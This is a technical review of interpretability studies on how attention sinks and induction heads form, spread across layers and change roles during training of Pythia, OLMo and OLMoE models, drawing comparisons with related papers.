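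The number of sink heads can also jump without a jump in attention. By the formula inferred earlier, a head needs at most about 11% of its attention on the first token to qualify as a sink at 30×. If most of OLMo's heads were just below that threshold at 117 billion tokens, a modest further increase would have reclassified them all as sinks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes this problem in Pythia models, where sinks emerge gradually and a rule based on each head's strongest target misses heads that are still becoming sinks. The paper instead looks for heads whose attention to the first token increases at every position between two checkpoints. Plotting average attention to the first token in OLMo would show whether attention changed as abruptly as the number of sink heads.

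The cutoff matters less at the end of training, when OLMo has 207 sink heads at 30× and 202 at Xu's stricter 50× cutoff.

### Which layers get sinks?

Each of the three models has 16 layers, numbered from 0. At 6.3 billion tokens, Pythia has its first 14 sink heads, in layers 6–8 and 10–14. By 21 billion tokens, seven of the eight heads in layer 4 are also sink heads. Layers 2 and 3 never develop any. In OLMoE, sink heads first appear in layers 7–10 and 12–13, and don't appear in layer 2 until 2,516 billion tokens, about halfway through training.

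Xu describes this as sinks spreading outward from the middle of the network. That fits Pythia and OLMoE better than OLMo, where all 19 sink heads at 117 billion tokens are in layers 3–5. By 264 billion, 11 of the 16 heads in OLMo's layer 2 are sinks, but only six in the last layer are. Xu also says that layer 2 acquired sinks about 26 times later than layer 4 in OLMo. That figure assumes layer 4 acquired them at 10 billion tokens, which is doubtful. If layer 4 is dated to 117 billion instead, the factor is about 2.3, the gap between two consecutive checkpoints.

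None of the three models has a sink head in layer 0 or 1 at any sampled checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural floor, meaning that it results from the transformer's design and not from what the model learned. Three models, each trained once, are little evidence for this, and other models are counterexamples to the general claim.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, tested Llama models with and without the special start token. They counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first position exceeded 30%. They published averages over all layers from a given depth upward, and subtracting one average from the next, weighted by the number of layers, gives the approximate share in each early layer:

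| Model | Layer 0, with start token | Layer 1, with start token | Layers 0 and 1, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 99% | About 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | Nearly 100% | About 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | Nearly 100% | About 0% |

With a start token, nearly every head in layer 1 has a sink. Without a start token, essentially no heads in the first two layers have one, as Xu found. The share of heads with sinks from layer 2 upward hardly changes. Xu describes random filler at the beginning of the test text but doesn't mention a start token, and Peng and colleagues note that Pythia doesn't use one. The floor is therefore probably specific to text without a start token. Rerunning Xu's test with a fixed first token would check this, at least in models that saw such a token during training.

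Whether the test text includes a start token can affect how many sinks are measured beyond the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, removing the start token cut the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2% across the whole model. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back each token can attend.

### How a model recognises the first position

A start token is recognisable by its identity even in layer 0, whereas in models with rotary encoding, nothing in the initial vector of an arbitrary first word marks it as first. The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, soon makes the first word distinguishable. It can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is a single value vector. At later positions, heads average several value vectors, which partly cancel out.

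Peng and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a simple model. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a shared direction, but otherwise point in random directions. If $p_i$ are the attention weights, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 50 tokens, the squared length is about 0.27. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the measured length of layer 0's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. The MLPs in the first two layers turn this small difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. Heads in later layers can then use that direction to identify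 the first position.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested the cause of attention sinks directly in Llama-2-7B. When they stopped a token in the middle of the text from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. They could also create a sink by amplifying the difference between a token's attention output and the average value vector. Making the output vector longer did not create a sink, so length alone can't be the signal the model uses.

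This gives a good reason for layer 0 to have no sinks when there is no start token. The case for layer 1 is weaker. Xu argues that layer 1 can't have useful sinks because layer 0 has none and so hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. But a head that doesn't attend to the first token still combines information from the others. Layer 0 also gives the first token a distinctive output that a layer 1 head could use to identify it. This signal may be too weak before the next MLP amplifies it, and its strength depends on training as well as architecture.

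The depth at which sinks begin also varies. Attention to the first token rises abruptly around layer 2 in Llama-2-7B, but only from the fifth layer in a 152-million-parameter model that Li, Jiang and colleagues trained. Pythia 1B ends training with no sinks below layer 4. It may amplify the first token's vector later than Llama does. Measuring the vector's length after each layer would test this.

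### What makes sinks emerge during training?

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained many small models, changing one part of the setup at a time. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, trained on a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile. To identify sinks, they used the 30% rule that Peng and colleagues later adopted. Sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens, and about 18% of heads had one by the end of training.

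In this small model, sinks appeared at about the same point in training as induction does in Pythia. A long delay between the two therefore seems less likely to be a general rule, although the results can't be compared directly with Xu's dates because model size, training recipe and measurement differ.

Optimisation had a large effect on attention sinks. A lower learning rate delayed sinks and left fewer, even when the model trained for longer to compensate. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, raised the share of heads with sinks from 15% without it to 41% at 0.5. At 5.0 the sinks disappeared, but the model was barely learning. Changing the batch size alone made no difference.

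The sinks also disappeared when Gu and colleagues reduced the amount of distinct training text from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million, while keeping the number of steps fixed. They report further evidence that overfitting was not the cause. They also found that sinks don't require meaningful text. In Llama-2-7B, 92% of heads had a sink on natural text and 90% had one on random tokens. Xu's use of random sequences therefore probably did not create the sinks observed on them.

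The sink doesn't have to be on the first token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second. They also gave each head a learned extra key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. Prediction error stayed about the same. When they gave the extra key a long value vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. This fits the idea that sinks absorb surplus attention.

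Softmax creates that need by forcing the weights to sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

With unscaled sigmoid attention, a head can give every token a low weight, and the share of heads with a sink fell to 0.4%. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised it to 30%, so the constraint on the sum matters more than the exact shape of the function. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with the unscaled sigmoid. This comparison required converting the sigmoid weights into shares after the fact, but the sigmoid models also lacked the unusually large first-token activations that normally accompany sinks.

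Later experiments show that removing the constraint can worsen the loss and that there are other ways to suppress sinks. In Gu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, validation loss was slightly higher with sigmoid attention (3.10) than with softmax (3.07). Li, Jiang and colleagues found that their smaller sigmoid model learned more slowly and ended with a worse loss. They then kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size at every position, which removes the first token's advantage. This suppressed sinks and lowered the average validation loss over four runs from 2.78 to 2.74. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) found that learned gates on the attention output also weaken first-token concentration during training.

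Softmax therefore helps explain why heads use a sink, and the first token's unmixed output helps explain why the sink forms there. These explanations do not establish whether sinks help the model. Peng and colleagues improved training with two changes that made first-token sinks form earlier, while Li, Jiang and colleagues improved it by suppressing those sinks. Both studies' changes affected more than the timing of sinks, so neither result shows that forming sinks earlier or later is better in itself.

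Studies that track only the first token can also miss other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents sinks that form in middle layers on uninformative tokens elsewhere in the text. These sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more prominent after further training on large amounts of mathematics, such as the training that turned Qwen2 into Qwen2-Math. Xu's three models are small base models, so tracking only the first token probably captures most of their sinks.

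## Do the same heads carry induction throughout training?

Induction heads form early in all three of Xu's models, but in Pythia 1B and OLMoE most of the first heads to pass the screen no longer pass it at the end of training, and other heads have started to pass. The models keep the ability to do induction during this change in heads, which Xu calls turnover.

On Xu's test, accuracy in Pythia and OLMoE fell from about 10% or more when induction first appeared to less than 5% at the end of training. Some heads may therefore have declined because the models came to rely less on repeats in random text, rather than because other heads replaced them.

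### How much do the first and last circuits overlap?

Xu compares the formation circuit $F$ with the final circuit $E$ using the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of heads in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(F,E) = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F \cup E|}$$

Overlap ranges from 0, for circuits with no heads in common, to 1, for identical circuits. Xu reports an overlap of 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE.

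The paper doesn't report the head counts behind these values, so the counts below are reconstructed from its other figures. The final circuits have three, three and four heads. At least five heads pass the screen at formation in Pythia and OLMoE, while OLMo never has five. Each model's final circuit also includes a head that was missing at formation. Only one set of counts per model fits all these constraints.

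| Model | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | In both | In either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |

Pythia loses three heads and gains one, and OLMoE loses three and gains two. OLMo keeps its one early head and adds two. A circuit that grows from one head to three can't have an overlap above 0.33, so OLMo's overlap isn't evidence that any head was replaced.

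Pythia's two circuits overlap more than we would expect by chance, even at 0.33. If we picked five heads and then three heads at random from Pythia's 128, the two sets would share two or more heads less than 0.5% of the time.

When circuits are this small, the measured overlap depends heavily on the choice of checkpoint. Xu dates the start of induction in OLMo to about 10 billion tokens, when two of the three final heads already pass the screen. That checkpoint would give an overlap of 0.67. The reported 0.33 fits the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens, where one final head passes.

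At least one OLMo head also seems to have dropped out during training. Three heads pass the screen at 23 billion tokens, but the three final heads don't all pass it until the end of training, at 3,048 billion, so the two sets must differ by at least one head. Xu states that no OLMo heads drop, which is true between the first and last circuits but apparently not at the checkpoints between them. The head that dropped out may have been marginal, since Xu mentions that some heads hover near the 50× threshold.

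### Which heads fall and which rise?

The table lists the induction selectivity of the heads for which Xu gives figures. L7·H15 stands for head 15 of layer 7.

| Model | Head | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L7·H15 | 165× | 3× |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L6·H1 | 156× | 1× |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L10·H2 | 59× | 20× |
| Pythia 1B | L5·H7 | 164× | About 50× |
| Pythia 1B | L4·H4 | 172× | 182× |
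| Pythia 1B | L7·H0 | Below 50× | 113× |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | L9·H8 | 25× | 165× |
| OLMo 1B | L12·H8 | 1× | 56× |

L7·H15 and L6·H1 were OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at formation. By the end of training, L6·H1 attends to B no more than to an ordinary token. Pythia's heads change less. Its second-strongest early head, L5·H7, ends close to the threshold, while the strongest, L4·H4, stays between 148× and 182× at every checkpoint from formation onward.

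Xu also reports that the participation ratio of the declining heads fell along with their induction scores, which is some evidence that the heads' outputs changed as well as their attention.

The heads that join late contribute to induction in OLMoE. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at formation, which was at most a sixth of the model's accuracy, and by 4.3 points at the end, which was about 90% of it. The late heads became more important, but this doesn't show that the declining heads stopped contributing, because several heads can support the same prediction.

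### Why can we find most of the final heads so early?

Xu also found that the screen recovers two-thirds of the final circuit after 0.3% of training in OLMo, 0.8% in OLMoE and 2% in Pythia. This is compatible with turnover because these figures measure recall, the share of final heads that already pass the screen. They don't measure how many other heads pass it too.

At 6 billion tokens, Pythia has five induction heads, including two of the three final ones, so recall is 67% and precision is 40%. At 20 billion tokens, OLMoE also has 40% precision, with 50% recall. By 41 billion tokens, three of OLMoE's four final heads must pass, since two of four would fall short of two-thirds.

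The remaining heads can take much longer to appear. The full final circuit is first present at 80 billion tokens in Pythia, 1,677 billion in OLMoE and 3,048 billion in OLMo.

Xu recommends intermediate checkpoints as a more efficient way to find circuits. They are a good place to look for candidates, but a researcher screening Pythia at 6 billion tokens could not have told from the scores alone that L4·H4 (172×) would last and L5·H7 (164×) would fade.

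### Do sink heads ever stop being sinks?

Xu applied the same comparison to sink heads and found no dropouts in any model at any threshold. At the 50× threshold, the number of sink heads rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

Other kinds of head do drop out. At formation, OLMoE had 37 heads that attended mainly to the current token. At the end it had 44, but 22 of the original 37 no longer did so and 29 others had started to, an overlap of 0.23, which is lower than for induction heads. OLMoE's previous-token heads also changed, though less. In Pythia and OLMo, fewer than ten heads dropped out of either class.

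Xu concludes that once a head becomes a sink, it stays one, but the evidence for this is narrower than the final counts suggest. The figures for OLMoE imply that dropouts are heads that qualify as sinks at formation but not at the end. If so, only 22 sink heads across the three models could have counted as dropouts, and the comparison would miss any head that became a sink later and then stopped being one.

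Xu's counts by layer suggest that this happened at least once. All 16 heads in layer 11 of OLMo have the sink label at 264 billion tokens, but only 15 have it at the end. The sixteenth head may still attend strongly to the first token, because its score for another class could have overtaken its sink score. One lost label among about 180 is far below the rate for the early induction heads of Pythia and OLMoE, which was three in five.

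Part of the difference may come from how far heads are from the threshold. Of OLMo's 207 sink heads at the end of training, only about five score between 30× and 50×, so small fluctuations would rarely change a sink head's classification. Induction heads such as L12·H8, at 56×, are much closer to the threshold.

### How much depends on the threshold and the ratio?

Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30× to 100× and found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5. The overlap was incomplete at every threshold, but its exact size is uncertain. In Pythia, a single head, L5·H7, can account for much of the range. Counting it as part of the final circuit would raise the overlap from 0.33 to 0.5.

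A threshold of 50× also leaves out changes among weaker heads. In Pythia, 20 heads scored above the noise floor for induction at about 2 billion tokens, 33 at 10 billion, 43 at 168 billion and 33 at the end of training. Xu doesn't report whether the final 33 are the same heads as the 33 at 10 billion tokens.

Labels based on attention also vary with the test text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads from their attention patterns and found that only 77–87% of heads got the same label across different input samples. Xu avoids this source of variation between checkpoints by using the same sequences at each one. Still, the few dropouts among the previous-token and self heads in Pythia and OLMo could be mostly noise of this kind. The loss of 22 of 37 self heads in OLMoE is much harder to explain that way.

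For some heads, the fall may come from how Xu calculates the ratio. L10·H2's induction score falls from 59× to 20×, and its first-token score ends at 585×. By the formula inferred earlier, the head started with about 19% of its attention on B and ended with about 70% on the first token. If the first token had drawn that attention evenly from all other positions, B would have kept about 6%. If the baseline includes the first token, this gives a score of about 15×, so the growing sink could explain the entire fall. If the baseline excludes the first token, which fits the Pythia scores better, the head did lose about two-thirds of its preference for B.

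That explanation doesn't work for L6·H1. It ends with a duplicate-token score of 226×, or at most 47% of its attention on the first A. Taking that attention evenly from the other positions would only roughly halve the weight on B, but the head's induction score fell from 156× to 1×.

A head could also keep copying while its measured pattern disappears. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained with a penalty on attention to B. The model no longer showed the usual induction pattern, but it learned to read the information it needed from the positions next to B. Xu's models had no such penalty, so there is no particular reason to expect the same of them. Checking their attention to those neighbouring positions would be a simple way to rule it out.

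### Do heads swap roles in other tasks?

Researchers have found similar changes in Pythia models on other tasks, often using methods that don't depend on an attention threshold. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

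Name-mover heads copy the correct name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 took on this role after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this behaviour late in training, just as another head became stronger at it. Performance remained stable throughout.

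Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the model's method had changed along with the heads. They measured how much of the model's performance on the name task depended on each of three steps, including the final step of copying the name. These shares stayed fairly steady and were mostly above 50%. The model seems to have kept the same method while different heads carried it out. The team suggested that other heads compensate when one changes, but did not test this.

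Their circuits also became more stable as models grew. This may be partly because larger models had larger circuits, so changing one head affected the overlap less. Xu's circuits have at most five heads, so changing even one head shifts their overlap a lot.

The closest parallel to Xu's result is *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Pythia 1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The model reached 99.0% accuracy by about 4 billion tokens and still had 94.8% at the end of training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By about 38 billion tokens, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so through the end of training.

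Yao and colleagues identified these heads by replacing a head's output and measuring how the model's choice of verb changed. In separate tests, they replaced it with the head's average output and with its output on the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. A quirk of Xu's selectivity ratio therefore can't explain this turnover. They also studied ten training runs of Pythia 410M, and no model they examined had the same three leading heads at 4 billion tokens and at the end of training. A change in just one of the three would be enough to produce this result.

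The rest of the circuit changed less than the heads did. Yao and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by their importance at the position of the sentence's subject. Of the 21 neurons in the circuit at 38 billion tokens, 18 were still in it at the end of training. Many of the important neurons had switched the head through which they affected the prediction.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a less orderly change in Pythia 1B. They had the model close nested brackets and removed heads one at a time. The table shows how much each removal lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket. A negative number means the removal raised it.

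| Training tokens | L7·H4 | L7·H5 | L7·H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.280 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| 6 billion | −0.139 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| 10 billion | 0.111 | 0.137 | 0.279 |
| 67 billion | −0.242 | −0.080 | 0.123 |
| 300 billion | −0.053 | −0.027 | 0.219 |

L7·H4 matters most at first and L7·H2 at the end, but the effect of removing L7·H4 changes sign several times in between. The effect of removing a single head can also change even if the head itself doesn't. In the model's first layer, removing all eight heads at 67 billion tokens lowered the preference by 2.80, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33. The heads had become less able to compensate for one another, so each looked more important on its own even though the group mattered less. Testing groups of heads at every checkpoint would help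 distinguish a head that takes over a role from one that only looks more important because other heads no longer compensate for its removal.

A head's attention pattern can also strengthen without its role growing. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a fixed set of heads through 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. Their attention increasingly resembled its final form, but their contribution to the tested tasks did not grow with it. Xu's removal of the late-joining OLMoE heads is therefore better evidence of their role in induction than their rising scores are.

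None of these studies explains why the heads change, but Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples that most influence one induction head also matter for induction more broadly, which is some evidence that training favours induction without favouring particular heads.

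*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that when induction heads' weights were reset to random values during training, the model grew new induction heads and ended up with more than it would normally have had. When the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads was also reset, training got stuck and every head's induction score rose. Models can therefore rebuild induction after a sudden loss, but a reset is far more abrupt than the declines in Xu's models, so the experiment doesn't show whether new heads appear there because old ones fade, or old ones fade because new ones appear.

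## What happens to induction heads that become attention sinks?

Four of the early induction heads in Xu's study end training as sink heads. Three are the heads that drop out of Pythia 1B's induction circuit, and the fourth is L10·H2 in OLMoE. At the end of training, the Pythia heads have first-token selectivities between 83× and 184×, and L10·H2 has one of 585×. By then, removing them makes almost no difference to accuracy on the induction test.

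| Heads removed | Change in accuracy at formation | Change at the end | z-score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three former induction heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B, final circuit | Not reported | −3.8 points | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, L10·H2 alone | Not reported | −0.3 points | −1.1 |

A change of 0.3 points is six sequences out of 2,000, well within the noise of the random controls. Xu concludes that heads stop contributing to induction when they become sinks, and calls such heads "causally retired".

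The effect of removing the three heads fell from 10.2 points at formation to zero at the end, partly because Pythia's accuracy by then was only 4.05%. The lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole change, though. Xu doesn't give Pythia's accuracy at formation, but a 124-million-parameter model scores 16.1% on the same test. If Pythia's accuracy was similar, removing the heads eliminated nearly two-thirds of its correct answers at formation. The same share at the end would be about 50 of its 81 correct answers, but removing the heads didn't reduce that total. Unless accuracy at formation was far higher than 16.1%, the heads did become less important on the test.

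The evidence that L10·H2 stopped contributing to induction is weaker, because we don't know that it ever contributed much. Xu removed it at formation only together with two heads that had much higher induction scores. L10·H2 may have attended to B early in training with little effect on the prediction.

### How much do these heads still attend to B?

Xu describes such a head as putting its attention on the first token and doing nothing relevant to induction. This description fits L10·H2 better than it fits Pythia's L5·H7, which ends training close to the threshold for the induction circuit.

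The table compares these two heads with L11·H14 in Pythia 410M, which Xu also labels a sink head. The shares of attention are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that Xu's baseline leaves out all the named targets, as the Pythia scores suggest, and that each head gives little extra attention to unlisted targets.

| Head | First-token score | Induction score | Share on first token | Share on B | Effect of removal |
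|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M L11·H14 | 287× | 124× | 44% | 19% | Halves accuracy |
| Pythia 1B L5·H7 | 83–184× | About 50× | 22–38% | 10–13% | None, when removed with two others |
| OLMoE L10·H2 | 585× | 20× | 69% | 2% | −0.3 points |

A high first-token score doesn't show that a head is idle. L11·H14 has a higher score than any of the three Pythia 1B heads, yet removing it alone halves the model's correct answers on the induction test, from about 74 to 37. That is a large change for one head among 384, although the model had only 3.7% accuracy to begin with and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports no random control for this removal.

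The shares for L11·H14 are also averages over 2,000 sequences, so they could fit two different behaviours. The head might divide its attention in much the same way on every sequence, or it might attend almost entirely to B on some sequences and to the first token on most of the others. In the second case, it would be an induction head that is inactive on much of the test. Plotting its attention to B for each sequence would distinguish the two.

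### Could the former induction heads be backups?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* mentions three unnamed heads in Pythia 1B that score between 30× and 50× for induction, and describes them as combining first-token attention with induction. L5·H7 is almost certainly one of them, because it ends near 50× but isn't in the final circuit. The other two may also be former induction heads, but Xu's text doesn't give those heads' final induction scores.

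If the two groups are the same, the heads might be redundant rather than inert. Removing them would do no harm while the final circuit is intact, because that circuit would supply the same prediction. But in Xu's threshold experiment, removing the final circuit and keeping the other three heads reduces the number of sequences the model gets right from 81 to five, so the three heads can't perform induction on their own. They may help a little, since removing them as well leaves only one correct answer, but a difference of four answers is weak evidence.

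Counting correct answers could also miss a larger contribution. A more sensitive test would be to compare B's average score when each group is removed separately with its average score when both are removed.

L5·H7 may also attend to B without copying it. OLMo's L12·H8 may do the same. It ends at 56×, but removing it along with OLMo's two strongest induction heads has no measurably greater effect than removing those two alone. L12·H8 counts as part of the final circuit and L5·H7 as retired, even though neither head has a measurable effect on the test.

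### Retired or dormant?

A retired head contributes nothing to induction on any text, while a dormant head is idle on some texts and active on others. Xu ablated the former induction heads only on random tokens, so we can't tell from the results whether those heads are retired or dormant.

According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied three heads in Llama-2-7B in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. They set a head's output to zero and measured the change in the model's loss, which could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. A head that was dormant on Wikipedia could be removed there without changing the loss, so someone who tested it only on Wikipedia might have concluded that the model never used it.

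Induction heads are natural candidates for dormancy because they usually attend to the first token when they find no earlier match. But this behavior can't fully explain Xu's results, since every test sequence contains a match. At the end of training, the heads respond less to a kind of match that they responded to strongly when they formed.

The heads may now need a longer match. In Xu's test, A is the only token that matches, and the text before each A is random filler. In ordinary text, a repeated name or phrase often contains several matching tokens in a row. A head that responded only to two or more matching tokens would appear inactive on Xu's test but would still copy repeated phrases. Alternatively, the heads may have specialised in certain kinds of text, such as code. The overall fall in Pythia's accuracy on random text fits both explanations, but it also fits the heads having stopped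 doing induction.

Xu's check on natural text doesn't show whether the former induction heads are retired or only dormant on random text. It covered OLMoE's four final induction heads, which don't include L10·H2, and Xu did no such check for Pythia 1B. Repeating it with the former induction heads would be a good test. If removing them made predictions worse where earlier text repeats, they would be only dormant. If removing them made no difference on prose, code and long repeated passages, retirement would be much more likely.

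### Why might training favour attention to one token?

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The paper studies a simplified attention head whose output is a weighted average of value vectors. Training adjusts both the value vectors and the scores that determine the weights to make the output point in a fixed target direction $\beta_*$. Many solutions work equally well, including spreading attention evenly over all the tokens.

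Let $a_i$ be the score of token $i$, $s_i$ its attention weight after softmax, and $u_i$ the dot product of its value vector with $\beta_*$, so that a higher $u_i$ means a more useful value vector. With logistic loss, which resembles the loss used to train language models, the scores and value vectors change at these rates:

$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_i = \gamma\,\|\beta_*\|^2\, s_i, \qquad \bar u = \sum_j s_j u_j$$

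The factor $\gamma$ is positive and shrinks as the output improves. The first equation means that a token's score rises if its value vector is more useful than the weighted average and falls if it is less useful. The second means that the value vectors of tokens that receive more attention improve faster.

Together, the two equations amplify small differences. Suppose two tokens each have half the attention, with $u_1 = 1.0$ and $u_2 = 0.8$. The average is 0.9, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. When the weights reach 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's value vector improves 1.5 times as fast as the second's. This widens the gap in usefulness, which shifts more attention to the first token.

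Varre and colleagues prove that, if attention starts out even, all of it eventually goes to the token whose value vector was most useful at the start. This happens slowly because the total push towards that token grows only with the logarithm of training time. With squared error instead of logistic loss, the error shrinks so quickly that the weights usually stop changing before one token has all the attention. The effect doesn't appear with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately without comparing it to an average.

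The paper also compares two language models with 7 billion parameters and finds that heads in the one with softmax attention gave a larger share of their attention to a single token than heads in the one with sigmoid attention. This fits the theory but doesn't show that these particular equations are the cause.

The theory is better at explaining why attention might concentrate on one token than why an induction head would change its target. In the simplified model, the token that is ahead stays ahead, so a head that already favoured B would keep favouring it unless something else first made attending to B less useful. This could happen because a token that recurs in ordinary text is often followed by a different token the second time. If other heads already copy B when copying helps, an extra copying head might do more harm than good. B's value vector would then be less useful than average,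 and training would lower B's score. Xu's experiments don't test this explanation.

The theory also predicts a sink that doesn't match an idle head. An idle head's sink token must have a value vector close to zero, but in the theory the favoured token's value vector keeps growing in the target direction, so the head adds the same large vector at every position. If Xu's former induction heads had done this, zeroing them would probably have changed the model's predictions, unless later layers did not depend on that vector.

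### Sinks in models trained on induction

Varre and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers to do induction, and this experiment is more directly relevant to Xu's heads. Each sequence began with a start token and several random tokens, followed by a cue that pointed to one of the random tokens. The model then had to predict the token that had come right after that random token. The random tokens themselves were unpredictable.

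They varied how much those unpredictable positions counted in training:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{random}} + L_{\text{induction}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the average loss on the random tokens. A second-layer head counted as a sink head if, at the random positions, it put more than 90% of its attention on the start token. When $\lambda$ was 0.2, softmax models developed sink heads. When $\lambda$ was zero, almost no sink heads formed with any type of attention, and most heads duplicated one another.

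Sinks therefore formed when softmax tended to concentrate attention and training also penalized copying at positions with nothing useful to copy. The softmax tendency alone was not enough. At a random position, the best prediction gives every token the same probability, so copying an earlier token makes the prediction worse. With $\lambda$ at zero, these errors did not add to the loss. Pretraining counts errors at every position, so it penalizes unhelpful copying in ordinary language models throughout training.

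The experiment also shows why a sink label doesn't rule out induction. Varre and colleagues kept only models that reached more than 95% accuracy on the induction task, but measured sinks only at positions where induction wasn't possible. A head could therefore count as a sink and still copy the right token at the end of the sequence. Xu instead measures heads at positions where a match is always available. Using both measurements on L5·H7 and L10·H2 at each checkpoint would show whether these heads became sinks everywhere or first became inactive on text without repeats.

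### Does a head's output show inactivity better than its attention?

A head can be inactive without attending to the first token, for instance by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore compared 12 measures of inactivity in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The measures were based on attention weights, value vectors or the size of a head's output.

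The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output vector, divided by the average for all heads in the same layer:

$$r_h = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|o_{h,i}\|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|o_{h',i}\|}$$

Here $o_{h,i}$ is the output of head $h$ at position $i$ before the output matrix acts on it, $N$ is the number of positions and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. A value of 0.1 means that the head's output is a tenth as long as the layer's average.

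To test each measure, they zeroed the outputs of the heads it flagged and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They chose the heads separately for each input, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
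|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The averages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they compare one measure with the best of 11 others, chosen separately for each model. But relative output length was the best of all 12 measures in eight of the models, so that choice doesn't fully explain the advantage.

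First-token attention was an especially poor indicator of inactive heads in OLMo-2, a later model family from the institute that made OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and it depended heavily on the text. In OLMo-2 7B Instruct, the cutoff that flagged 15% of heads was an average first-token attention of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. The cutoff for relative output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests. It is therefore risky to infer from first-token attention alone that L10·H2 is inactive, although Xu's ablation is better evidence than the sink score.

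Output size isn't a perfect guide either. The output matrix can lengthen or shorten what a head writes, and a small vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced a head's attention weights with a fixed pattern and recorded the immediate rise in loss. Output size predicted this rise less well than a measure of the head's influence on the residual stream did.

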